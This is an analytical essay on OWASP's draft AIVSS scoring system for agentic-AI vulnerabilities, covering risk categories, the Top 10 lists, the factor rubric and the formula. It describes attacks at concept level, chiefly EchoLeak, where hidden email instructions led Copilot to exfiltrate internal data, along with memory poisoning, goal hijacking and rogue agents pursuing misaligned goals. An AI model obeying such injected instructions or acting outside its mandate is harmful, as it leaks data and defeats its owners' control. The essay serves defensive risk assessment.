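EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that two official scorers rated differently under CVSS, is also hard to categorise because three steps of the attack each match a different core risk. Copilot first retrieved a stranger's email and used it as context for an answer, which fits memory manipulation. It then followed instructions hidden in the email, which fits goal manipulation. Finally, it collected internal data that the attacker had no right to see and passed it out of the company, which fits access control violation.

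An assessor could use OWASP's text to justify classifying EchoLeak under access control, memory manipulation or goal manipulation. OWASP describes it under access control, as a case of a "confused deputy". The term comes from a 1988 paper on operating systems and means a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. But OWASP also cites a paper on EchoLeak in its references for memory manipulation. In one scenario in that category, attackers send emails with hidden instructions, which an agent later retrieves and trusts. And OWASP introduces prompt injection as the technique attackers use for goal manipulation.

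EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, fits three categories, but OWASP's template for AIVSS reports accepts exactly one per finding. The choice doesn't change the score, since the formula doesn't use the category, but it can affect the repair. A team that classifies EchoLeak as a memory problem may screen what Copilot retrieves, while one that classifies it as an access problem may restrict what Copilot can send outside the company. Two companies hit by the same attack could also report it under different categories, which would make their pooled reports misleading about which category is most common. Entering EchoLeak as three findings would preserve more detail but count one vulnerability three times.

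OWASP acknowledges the overlap and says some of the repetition is intentional, because real incidents often combine several risks. It also tries to distinguish the categories. A supply chain flaw spreads from a component to every agent built with it, whereas a cascading failure spreads between running agents, even if their components are sound. According to OWASP, orchestration exploitation differs from cascading failures because it abuses behaviour the designers intended.

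OWASP doesn't always keep to these boundaries. Two of its scenarios appear word for word under both supply chain and cascading failures. In one, attackers compromise a maintenance agent and falsify its predictions of equipment failure, which causes agents across a factory to shut down production. By OWASP's own test, this is a cascading failure rather than a supply chain problem, because no component came with a flaw that other agents inherited. In the other, attackers compromise a code review agent to insert backdoors, and the company sends infected updates to its customers. This scenario is harder to classify because the failure spreads from one running agent to the next inside the company, but the customers receive a compromised component from their supplier.

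### Flaws, attacks and consequences

The categories overlap partly because they describe different kinds of things. A vulnerability exists before any attack, so an owner should be able to find it in advance. Only supply chain risk and untraceability are defined as vulnerabilities in this sense. Four others are defined by what an attacker does, and cascading failures by what happens afterwards. The right-hand column below gives an example weakness that an assessor could record in each category.

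| Category | What the definition describes | A weakness behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | A harmful result with many possible causes | The agent can delete files without confirmation |
| Access control violation | An attack on permissions | The agent inherits its author's access rights |
| Cascading failures | A consequence | Nothing limits how often connected agents retry |
| Orchestration exploitation | An attack on coordination | Agents act on messages without checking the sender |
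| Identity impersonation | A deception, intended or not | The company's directory admits new agents without proof of identity |
| Memory manipulation | An attack on stored context | Text from one user stays in memory for the next |
| Critical-systems interaction | A dangerous setting | One sensor's readings are enough to make the agent unlock a door |
| Supply chain | A flaw in a component | The agent installs packages from unverified sources |
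| Untraceability | A missing safeguard | Logs from different systems share no identifier |
| Goal manipulation | An attack on the agent's instructions | The agent obeys instructions in the text it retrieves |

The distinction matters for scoring because an assessor has to know what a weakness is before scoring it. For example, a CVSS score depends partly on what access an attacker needs. An assessor can't determine that from "goal manipulation" alone, but can from "the agent obeys instructions in incoming email", because anyone can send an email.

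Assessors can also count the same consequences twice. Suppose an agent accepts messages without checking who sent them, and a forged message sets off a chain of failures in five other agents. If the assessor scores the missing check and counts the chain as part of its impact, that score covers all the damage. Scoring the chain again as a separate finding would count the damage twice.

Untraceability is hard to score under CVSS because poor logging doesn't by itself leak data, alter it or block access to it. It therefore counts as having no impact and scores zero, even though good logs can make the difference between finding an intruder in a day and finding one in a year. To give poor logging a higher score, an assessor has to attach it to another flaw that better logs would have helped to expose.

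### The agentic Top 10 and rogue agents

OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose first edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. It is a list of risks for developers and security teams to check, and it has no scoring formula. OWASP says that the list drew largely on the AIVSS categories, and version 0.8 maps each entry to one main category and two overlapping ones:

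| Agentic Top 10 entry | Main AIVSS category | Overlapping categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Goal manipulation | Memory manipulation; critical systems |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | Tool misuse | Orchestration; critical systems |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Access control | Impersonation; untraceability |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain | Tool misuse; orchestration |
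| 5. Unexpected code execution | Tool misuse | Access control; critical systems |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Memory manipulation | Goal manipulation; cascading failures |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Orchestration | Access control; impersonation |
| 8. Cascading failures | Cascading failures | Orchestration; memory manipulation |
| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | Impersonation | Goal manipulation; access control |
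| 10. Rogue agents | Access control | Untraceability; goal manipulation |

OWASP explains that the Top 10 emphasises attackers' techniques and the ways agents fail, while AIVSS uses vulnerability classes suited to scoring. Several AIVSS definitions also describe techniques, so the two differ less than this explanation suggests. Five of the Top 10 entries closely match an AIVSS category with a similar name.

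The other matches are looser. No Top 10 entry has critical-systems interaction or untraceability as its main category, so a company that files its findings by the Top 10 may have no obvious place for an agent that controls a water plant or leaves no usable logs. Two Top 10 entries have tool misuse as their main category, and converting a report to AIVSS would merge them. Human–agent trust exploitation is also an imperfect match for impersonation, because a user can trust an agent too much even when the agent is what it appears to be.

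Access control appears in five of the ten rows, more than any other category, because agents so often do harm by using their permissions on behalf of someone who shouldn't have had access to them. It is also the main category for rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose. AIVSS has no separate category for rogue agents because, according to OWASP, a rogue agent is an "emergent condition" that results from combined failures of access control, traceability and goal enforcement.

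There is a good case for this, because "the agent went rogue" describes an outcome and doesn't tell an engineer what to fix. But OWASP hasn't applied the same reasoning to cascading failures, which also result from other weaknesses and still have their own category. The mapping also misses an agent that pursues a harmful goal it acquired in training, without any attacker, and uses only the permissions its owner gave it. Such an agent wouldn't have violated access control, and its logs might be perfect. An assessor could file the case under tool misuse, since OWASP names poor alignment as one cause of it. But the three categories OWASP gives for rogue agents don't include tool misuse or orchestration exploitation, even though OWASP lists "rogue autonomy", in which one misaligned agent turns others against their goals, as a risk within orchestration exploitation.

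### Ranking by expert opinion

OWASP says that its ten core risks run in descending order of severity as experts assessed it. It also surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and describes the results in an appendix to version 0.8. The two orders are very different:

| Category | Place in the v0.8 list | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 2 | First |
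| Cascading failures | 3 | Low |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | Upper middle |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | Middle |
| Memory manipulation | 6 | Upper middle |
| Critical-systems interaction | 7 | Close behind first |
| Supply chain | 8 | Middle |
| Untraceability | 9 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 10 | Close behind first |

Survey contributors put goal manipulation near the top, though it is last in the list, and put cascading failures, which are third in the list, near the bottom. If categories in the same survey group are treated as tied, the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.1, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. The list order may reflect an earlier judgment or a different set of experts, but OWASP doesn't identify them. It released version 0.8 three months after the survey without changing the list order to match the survey.

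Some of the disagreement may come from an ambiguous question. An expert judging the damage once a cascade is under way will rank cascading failures high, because many systems are already down. An expert deciding which weakness to fix first may rank them low, because something else has to start the cascade. OWASP favours the second explanation for the survey result, saying that respondents' comments suggest they saw cascading failures and untraceability as consequences of other failures, not as low in impact.

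OWASP gives no sample size for the survey. It reports that the average scores of the ten risks were close together, with a maximum spread of 31% of the full range, and takes this as support for treating the risks as interdependent. Disagreement among respondents could also produce a narrow spread. If half of them ranked the risks from one to ten and the other half ranked them in reverse order, every risk would have the same average.

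The number of respondents also matters. If ten people each ranked the categories at random, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about a third of the scale, close to the 31% spread that OWASP found. With a hundred people, the typical difference would be about a tenth, so a 31% spread would be good evidence that some categories worried them more than others. OWASP says that contributors consistently put access control first, which counts against a purely random result, but without the sample size or the individual answers, a reader can't tell how reliable the rest of the order is.

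The respondents were also contributors to the project and may not represent security practitioners in general. OWASP calls the exercise one data point among many and says it doesn't replace the scoring method. A ranking of categories couldn't replace that method, because priority also depends on what the agent does. Poor logging in an agent that moves money between banks may deserve attention before tool misuse in an agent that books meeting rooms, regardless of how the two categories rank.

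### Votes mixed with incident data

OWASP has a separate list, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, for language models used as components of an application. The agentic Top 10 covers agents that act through tools, although the two lists overlap. Earlier editions of the LLM list relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For the 2026 edition, published on 3 August, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against a record of incidents (OWASP, 2026).

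For the new edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail for classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to assign a category. The project then gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. In a press release about the list, OWASP (2026) confirms that it tested the community's judgment against thousands of incidents but doesn't give the weights. The weights come from accounts of the list document, including Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and the one from ReversingLabs, which all give the same figures.

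The project's leaders told readers that they had kept most of the weight on the vote because the list is a consensus product, and one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn the views of hundreds of practitioners. By ReversingLabs' account, they wanted the data to be able to move an entry when opinion and evidence were far apart, but not to rewrite the list. The result was this:

| 2026 rank | Category | What it covers | 2025 rank |
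|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's wishes | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of private or confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or freedom than the job requires | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or platforms | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with what a model learns from or retrieves | 4 |
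| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or software rely on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of the instructions and tool descriptions given to a model | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that finds text for a model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it | 5 |

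Changes in rank since 2025 don't by themselves show the effect of the incident data, because the voters may also have changed their minds. The data's effect is clearest for misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh. Voters placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. Respan, a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, calls this the widest disagreement on the list. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the data also moved unbounded consumption higher than the vote alone would have. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed that rise to the resources and cost needed to deal with the problem. Both could have contributed.

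Excessive agency also made a large jump, but the vote and the incidents matched, so the data mostly confirmed its position. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputed the ranking in comments to ReversingLabs, arguing that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security flaws and that restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. This supports giving some agents the permissions they need for repairs, but it doesn't justify letting an agent send email when its job is only to read it, which is the kind of excess this category covers.

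Prompt injection kept first place, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The project's leaders, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, attribute the low count to good defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". They may be right, but there could be other causes. Companies can fix a vulnerability in a hosted service without telling anyone. And if the classifiers gave each incident a single category, some prompt injections would have been counted under other categories. An attack like EchoLeak starts as prompt injection and ends as sensitive information disclosure, and a short public report may mention only the leak.

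The weights also don't fully explain why prompt injection ranks first. It came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident record, so a weighted average of its two ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A category that came second in both would average 2 and rank above it. The project must therefore have used more than the ranks, such as the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote, or adjusted for the effect of defences. Invicti calls that effect the main reason prompt injection stays first. If the project leaders did adjust for it, expert judgment influenced the result twice, through the vote and through the interpretation of the data.

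Misinformation may have the opposite bias, because a lawyer who submits invented case citations can end up in the news, while a company that blocks a malicious email has nothing to report. Raw counts also give a trivial error the same weight as a serious breach. They measure how often a problem comes to public attention, which is closer to likelihood than to severity, whereas the AIVSS survey asked about severity. The two rankings could therefore differ even if both were accurate, and the incidents behind the LLM list can't show which of the AIVSS orders is better.

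Still, the voters could use the incident record to find out where their opinions might be wrong, and AIVSS contributors had no similar way to check theirs. Invicti argues that many teams still think of misinformation as a chatbot giving a user a bad answer, when a model's output may now trigger actions in other software. If a coding assistant invents a critical flaw and files a report about it, an engineer may lose hours looking for it. An OWASP project could check its agent categories the same way by collecting AIVSS reports from many companies, but the rule of one category per finding would limit what it could learn.

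A change in rank can also make old records misleading, because the LLM list uses each entry's rank as its identifier. Respan points out that LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. AIVSS reports identify categories by name, so OWASP could reorder the ten core risks to match its survey without changing the meaning of any existing finding. A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened its scope, and Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

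## The ten factors that measure an agent's capabilities

Ten properties of the agent affect a finding's AIVSS score, but the finding's category doesn't. OWASP calls these properties amplification factors because it expects each one to increase the damage a flaw can do. The assessor scores each factor 0 if the agent lacks the property, 0.5 if it has the property in a limited form, and 1 if it has it in full. The sum of the ten scores, from 0 to 10, determines how much AIVSS adds to the CVSS score.

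### The rubric

These are the levels in version 0.8 of OWASP's draft, slightly shortened:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for search and answers, not actions | Natural-language requests directly drive tools and plans |
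| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as one user's location | Broad signals drive its own decisions |
| Non-determinism | Fixed rules or a fixed random seed | Bounded variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Complete, traceable logs | Partial logs and unexplained reasoning | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
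| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switching, such as one role per tool | Takes on roles or crosses between customers' accounts as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Complex networks or swarms |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

### Scoring an office assistant

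Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, calendars and shared files. It accepts meetings and books rooms without asking, but an employee has to approve any email it drafts. An assessor might score it like this:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.5 | It changes the calendar alone but needs approval to send email |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can write only to calendars, room bookings and drafts |
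| Language | 1 | An employee's typed request sets off its actions |
| Context | 1 | Emails, calendars and files all shape its bookings |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its plans vary, but fixed rules block any other kind of action |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show each action but not the reason for it |
| Persistence | 1 | It remembers an employee's preferences from week to week |
| Identity | 0.5 | It books rooms under its own account and reads email under the employee's |
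| Multi-agent | 0.5 | It asks one other agent for flight times |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its instructions, tools or code |

The sum is 6.0, but several scores are debatable. An assessor who thinks that booking rooms hardly counts as a decision could lower context to 0.5. Another might doubt the guardrails and raise non-determinism to 1, or point out that stored preferences become part of the assistant's prompt and raise self-modification to 0.5. Depending on which changes are made, the sum could range from 5.5 to 7.0.

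Some of the uncertainty comes from the rubric. The levels for non-determinism depend on both how much an agent's behaviour varies and how well its guardrails work, so an agent with highly variable behaviour and strict guardrails fits neither 0.5 nor 1. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Predictability and Influence*, part of a separate, unfinished draft, measures only how much the outputs vary over repeated runs. The levels for memory have a similar problem. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation* has a middle level for an agent that remembers things within a session or for one user, so the office assistant would probably get 0.5 there instead of 1.

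### Ten equal weights

AIVSS adds the factors together, so they all carry the same weight. Switching an agent from structured inputs to natural-language control adds one point, the same as letting it act in live systems without a person's approval.

Summing the factor scores can produce odd rankings. For example, a research assistant might search a hospital's records with read-only tools. It takes requests in natural language, behaves unpredictably, keeps poor logs and remembers past sessions, so it scores 1 on four factors. A rule-based program might watch a company's whole network and be able to delete any server without approval. It scores 1 for autonomy, tools and context, and 0 for everything else. If each had a flaw with the same CVSS score, AIVSS would add more to the score of the research assistant's flaw, because the assistant's factors sum to 4 and the program's sum to 3.

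There are some good arguments for equal weights. CVSS already gives a higher score to a flaw that lets an attacker delete servers than to one that does little harm, so the factors don't have to measure the whole danger. A natural-language interface can also matter a great deal, since it may let anyone who can email the agent try to give it orders. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that equally weighted sums often predict outcomes nearly as well as carefully weighted ones, provided that each item is correctly counted as raising or lowering the prediction. Better weights would require evidence about how much each property adds to the harm from real attacks, and version 0.8 includes none.

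Excessive agency moved up in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications, which suggests that an agent's authority deserves extra weight. In AIVSS, the three factors closest to authority (autonomy, tools and identity) account for at most three of the ten points.

Equal weights also don't give the factors equal influence on a ranking, because some factors hardly vary. OWASP scores one example for each of its ten risk categories. Opacity is 1 in all ten examples and autonomy is 1 in nine, so neither does much to distinguish them. Self-modification has the lowest average, 0.5, and takes all three possible values. The sums range only from 6.5 to 9.5, so even the least agentic example scores above the office assistant.

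In the appendix on its contributor survey, OWASP says that the results justify "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but its formula doesn't weight the ten factors. OWASP couldn't have derived weights from the survey, because contributors ranked the ten categories of risk, not the factors. OWASP also publishes a table of the factors that matter most in each category, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the calculation doesn't use it. Counting only those factors wouldn't separate OWASP's ten examples any better, since in seven of them every factor listed for the category already scores 1.

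CERT/CC's draft replaces the sum with decision tables. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* covers autonomy, tool use, self-modification and goal-driven planning, a factor from an earlier AIVSS list. Each has three levels, and an agent gets the top rating, "high leverage", if at least two of the four are at their highest. The results differ from those of a sum:

| Levels of the four factors | Plain sum | CERT/CC rating |
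|---|---|---|
| Two highest, two lowest | 2.0 | High leverage |
| Four middle | 2.0 | Capable |
| One highest, three middle | 2.5 | Capable |

The table still treats the four factors alike, but two extreme properties count for more than four moderate ones. That makes sense for an agent with both powerful tools and the freedom to use them, but less sense in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, which applies the same rule to execution power and two other groups of factors. An agent that is opaque and adapts to a wide range of surroundings can be a "prime mover", which CERT/CC defines as an agent with broad autonomy, even if it can only read, and only with a person's approval.

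### Counting the same thing twice

AIVSS adds the factors to a CVSS score that may already include some of them. OWASP tells assessors to judge the impact on subsequent systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then measure much of that reach again.

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent that has access to a company's internal development systems. OWASP rates all three impacts on subsequent systems High because of that access. It then counts the access again, giving the tools factor a 1 for access to internal code-generation tools and the multi-agent factor a 1 for links to agents in the development pipeline. These two points add only about 0.1 to the final score, because the CVSS score is 9.4 and AIVSS can add just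 part of the remaining 0.6. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, they would add about 1.0.

The overlap also weakens OWASP's comparison of the reporting tool and the autonomous agent, which assumes both start with the same CVSS score. If the assessor has already raised the agent's CVSS score because of the systems the agent can reach, the factors raise the score again for the same reason.

Some overlap may be useful because CVSS rates harm to subsequent systems coarsely, and the tools factor could compensate for that. To do so, the factor would have to measure only the reach that CVSS misses, which the rubric doesn't require.

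Autonomy overlaps with User Interaction, the CVSS metric for what a victim has to do before an attack works. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the office assistant draft an email with client files attached. The attack fails unless the employee approves the draft, so User Interaction is Active, and the same approval step keeps autonomy at 0.5. If the firm removes that step, the CVSS score and the autonomy factor both go up. An assessor could also count the approval step a third time by treating it as a defence when choosing the mitigation factor, which lowers an AIVSS score for defences in place.

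OWASP makes another version of this mistake in its example of goal manipulation, where an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal over a long conversation. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to take part in the dialogue, and lowers autonomy to 0.5 because the attack needs continued human interaction. The attacker's participation shouldn't affect either score. CVSS counts only interaction by someone other than the attacker, and the autonomy factor is about whether a person approves the agent's actions, which the attacker isn't doing by sending messages.

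If the attacker can do the damage alone, User Interaction should be None, which raises the score in the official CVSS calculator from 2.1 to 6.3. If the harm depends on another user asking the assistant a question, Passive would be reasonable and the score would barely change. OWASP presents this example as a case where the agent's properties, not the underlying flaw, are the main source of risk. If the attacker can act alone, much of that contrast comes from the scoring error.

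*SkillVetBench*, the benchmark of agent skills, reports a CVSS score and its own agent-specific score side by side rather than adding them. It treats a large gap between the two as a warning that a skill may look harmless as code but be dangerous when an agent uses it. If both scores counted the same reach, the double counting would not inflate a total, but it would make the gap harder to interpret.

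### The agent or the flaw

OWASP is inconsistent about whether the factors describe the agent or an individual vulnerability. The rubric covers properties of the agent, such as whether it can act without a person's approval, and OWASP tells assessors to apply it to "the system". But OWASP also calls the resulting uplift a "vulnerability-specific score", and its report template records all ten factors separately for each vulnerability.

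The difference can be large. Suppose the office assistant uses a faulty library to open PDF attachments, and a malicious file can take over the server. If the factors describe the agent, the sum is 6.0, as before. If they describe the part each property plays in this attack, the sum falls to 2.0, because language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence drop to 0 when the file works whatever the model does.

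Scoring the ten factors once for the whole agent is simpler, but every flaw in that agent then gets the same sum. If the flaws also have the same threat multiplier and mitigation factor, AIVSS ranks them in the same order as CVSS, and the factors would help only in comparing flaws in different agents. Scoring the factors separately for each flaw can change the order within one agent, but it requires ten more judgments per flaw.

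OWASP's supply chain example mixes scoring the flaw with scoring the agent. An attacker contributes malicious code to an open-source library, and the code runs as soon as an agent starts. OWASP scores language 0 because the attack doesn't use natural language, and context 0 because the code runs without any. Both scores describe the flaw. The agent may well take instructions in natural language and draw on broad context, in which case scoring the agent would raise the sum from 6.5 to 8.5. But the tools score of 1 describes the agent, which has broad access to the system. OWASP's table of important factors adds to the confusion by listing all ten for supply chain risk and especially emphasizing self-modification, which scores 0 in the example.

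### Examples that stretch the rubric

Some of OWASP's scores describe neither the agent nor the flaw. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses an AI system to extort a chief executive with a deepfake, a convincing fake of a person's face or voice. OWASP scores opacity 1 because the deception is hard to detect, but the rubric defines opacity as the difficulty of tracing why an agent acted. A deepfake system could keep perfect logs and still fool its victim. The agent also belongs to the attacker, so its capabilities reveal little about any weakness the victim's company could fix.

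The memory example also applies self-modification too broadly. A disgruntled employee corrupts a database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. OWASP scores self-modification 1 on the grounds that the agent changes its own knowledge by retrieving the corrupted text. But the employee changed the database, and the agent only read it. The rubric reserves 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so the score should be 0 unless this agent can do one of those things.

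OWASP also sometimes uses persistence in its everyday sense, although the rubric defines it as an agent's memory. In the untraceability example, a programming mistake leaves gaps in the logs, and OWASP scores persistence at 0.5 because the gaps remain until someone fixes the mistake. By that reasoning, almost every unpatched flaw would score above zero for persistence.

Correcting one factor usually changes the final score only a little. With opacity at 0, the deepfake example falls from 9.3 to 9.0 and barely stays Critical. With self-modification at 0, the memory example falls from 8.9 to 8.4 and stays High. More seriously, assessors will look to these examples when the rubric is unclear and may copy their reasoning.

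Researchers who have used the factors have had to write stricter rules for scoring them. *Beyond the Mandate*, the analysis of an agent payment protocol, applied the factors to the specific flaw, so a factor gets 0 if it doesn't apply to the path of the attack. Non-determinism counts only when a language model's decision helps the attack succeed, and self-modification only when the agent can change its own code, prompt, tools, model settings or policy while running. For example, an attack that plants misleading text in a shopping agent's context scores 1 for non-determinism because it works only if the model acts on that text, while reusing a signed payment authorisation scores 0 for the same factor.

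Under those rules, the agent's design can still change the sum of the factors. The sum is 4.0 when a single agent reuses the payment authorisation. If several agents can use it at the same time, the multi-agent factor goes from 0 to 1 and the sum rises to 5.0, while the CVSS score stays at 8.9.

CERT/CC takes the opposite approach, recommending that the agent be assessed as a whole and reassessed after major updates instead of for every vulnerability. The office assistant's faulty PDF library and a prompt injection flaw would then share one rating. But CERT/CC's draft also leaves some ambiguity, because it still defines the autonomy level as a property "of a vulnerability".

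## How AIVSS computes a score

Version 0.8 of OWASP's AIVSS draft combines four inputs into a score from 0 to 10: the flaw's CVSS score, the sum of the agent's ten factors, and the assessor's judgements of how far exploitation has progressed and how good the defences are. The draft accepts only CVSS v4.0 scores, because version 3.1 uses different metrics.

### The formula and its constants

The calculation has two steps:

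- AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS) is the amount that the agent's abilities add to the CVSS score. It is part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 5, it is half the gap, though the threat multiplier may then reduce that amount. The assessor rounds the final score to one decimal place, with halves rounding up.

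| Input | Value | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are already using the flaw |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 | Working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists |
| Threat multiplier | 0.50 | There is no known exploit, and the flaw is theoretical |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 | Defences are absent or don't work |
| Mitigation factor | 0.83 | Defences are incomplete, unreliable or untested against realistic attacks |
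| Mitigation factor | 0.67 | Defences work, have passed tests and hold under real operating conditions |

The default threat multiplier is 0.97 because OWASP considers the difference between a proof of concept and a real attack negligible for agents. The exploit is often written in ordinary language, so an attacker does not need to compile it or adapt it to a particular machine. Attackers can also use AI systems to turn a proof of concept, or even a written description of a flaw, into a working attack.

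This reasoning makes the value of 0.50 harder to defend. If a description is enough to build an attack, a published flaw with no known exploit is also close to being attacked, so halving the uplift seems lenient. The discount makes more sense for a flaw that only the owner knows about.

The default mitigation factor is 1.00. OWASP argues that defences for agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or unvalidated, so an assessor who wants a lower value has to show that the defences reduce the chance of exploitation or the harm it does.

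### Tool misuse and goal manipulation

Two of OWASP's examples, both using the default constants, are at opposite ends of the CVSS scale. One is tool misuse by an agent with access to internal development systems. The other is goal manipulation of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers.

| Step | Tool misuse | Goal manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 9.4 (Critical) | 2.1 (Low) |
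| Gap between CVSS and 10 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Factor sum | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Gap × factor sum ÷ 10 | 0.540 | 5.135 |
| Multiplied by 0.97, which gives AARS | 0.524 | 4.981 |
| CVSS + AARS | 9.924 | 7.081 |
| Multiplied by 1.00 and rounded | 9.9 (Critical) | 7.1 (High) |

The online assistant is the less capable agent, but its flaw gets nearly ten times the uplift because the flaw's starting score was much further from 10. OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but the formula adds the most points to the mildest flaws, which is the opposite of what a multiplier would do.

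If nobody knew of an exploit for the goal manipulation flaw, the threat multiplier would be 0.50. The uplift would fall to 5.135 × 0.50 = 2.568 and the score to 4.7, which is Medium. The same change would lower the tool misuse score only from 9.9 to 9.7. The threat multiplier applies only to the uplift, so it has little effect on a flaw whose score comes almost entirely from CVSS.

It is unclear when "no known exploit" applies to prompt injection. Perhaps nobody has published an attack on this assistant, but talking a model out of its instructions over a long conversation is a familiar technique. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, the decision table at the top of that team's separate draft, treats a well-known method of exploitation as equivalent to a public proof of concept. An assessor who applied that rule here would keep the score at 7.1, while one who wanted to see an exploit for this assistant would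 report 4.7.

### How much the CVSS score still counts

Let k be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. It is the share of the gap that the uplift fills. Before mitigation, the formula becomes:

AIVSS = CVSS + k × (10 − CVSS) = 10k + (1 − k) × CVSS

The first part, 10k, is the same for every flaw with the same factor sum and threat multiplier. Each extra CVSS point adds only 1 − k to the final score. In the tool misuse example, k is 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.873, so each extra point adds 0.127. The table below shows the effect for several factor sums, with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

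| Factor sum | Score if CVSS is 1.0 | Score if CVSS is 5.0 | Score if CVSS is 9.0 | Lowest CVSS score that becomes Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | Any |

In an agent that scores 1 on every factor, even a trivial flaw gets about 9.7. Once attackers start using the flaw, k is exactly 1 and the score is 10, whatever the CVSS score. AIVSS also compresses the range of scores in OWASP's own ten examples, from 2.1 to 9.4 under CVSS to 7.1 to 10.0 under AIVSS. The CVSS scores cover all four severity bands, but AIVSS rates seven of the examples Critical and three High.

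One advantage of this compression is that disagreements about CVSS scores matter less. EchoLeak scores 8.7 (High) or 9.2 (Critical) in CVSS v4.0, depending on where the assessor draws Copilot's boundary. If Copilot has a factor sum of 6.0, the same as the accounting firm's office assistant, the AIVSS scores are 9.5 and 9.7, which are both Critical. But an assessor who also counts the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction starts from a CVSS score of 7.1 and ends at an AIVSS score of 8.8, which is High.

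The compression also hides differences between flaws. A flaw may have a low CVSS score because it gives an attacker almost nothing beyond, say, a library's version number. The agent's ability to move money or delete servers is irrelevant if the flaw doesn't let the attacker use it. The formula adds the uplift anyway, unless the assessor scores the factors for the specific flaw. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0, scoring the factors for the whole agent at 6.0 gives an AIVSS score of 6.7 (Medium), while scoring only the properties involved in the flaw at 2.0 gives 3.6 (Low).

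In the extreme case, the formula as written can give a Medium score to a flaw with no impact, such as poor logging considered on its own. OWASP gives its logging example a Low integrity impact, and AIVSS raises the score from 5.3 to 8.3. If an assessor set that impact to None, the CVSS score would be 0, but the agent's factors alone would still produce a score of 6.3, in the upper part of the Medium band.

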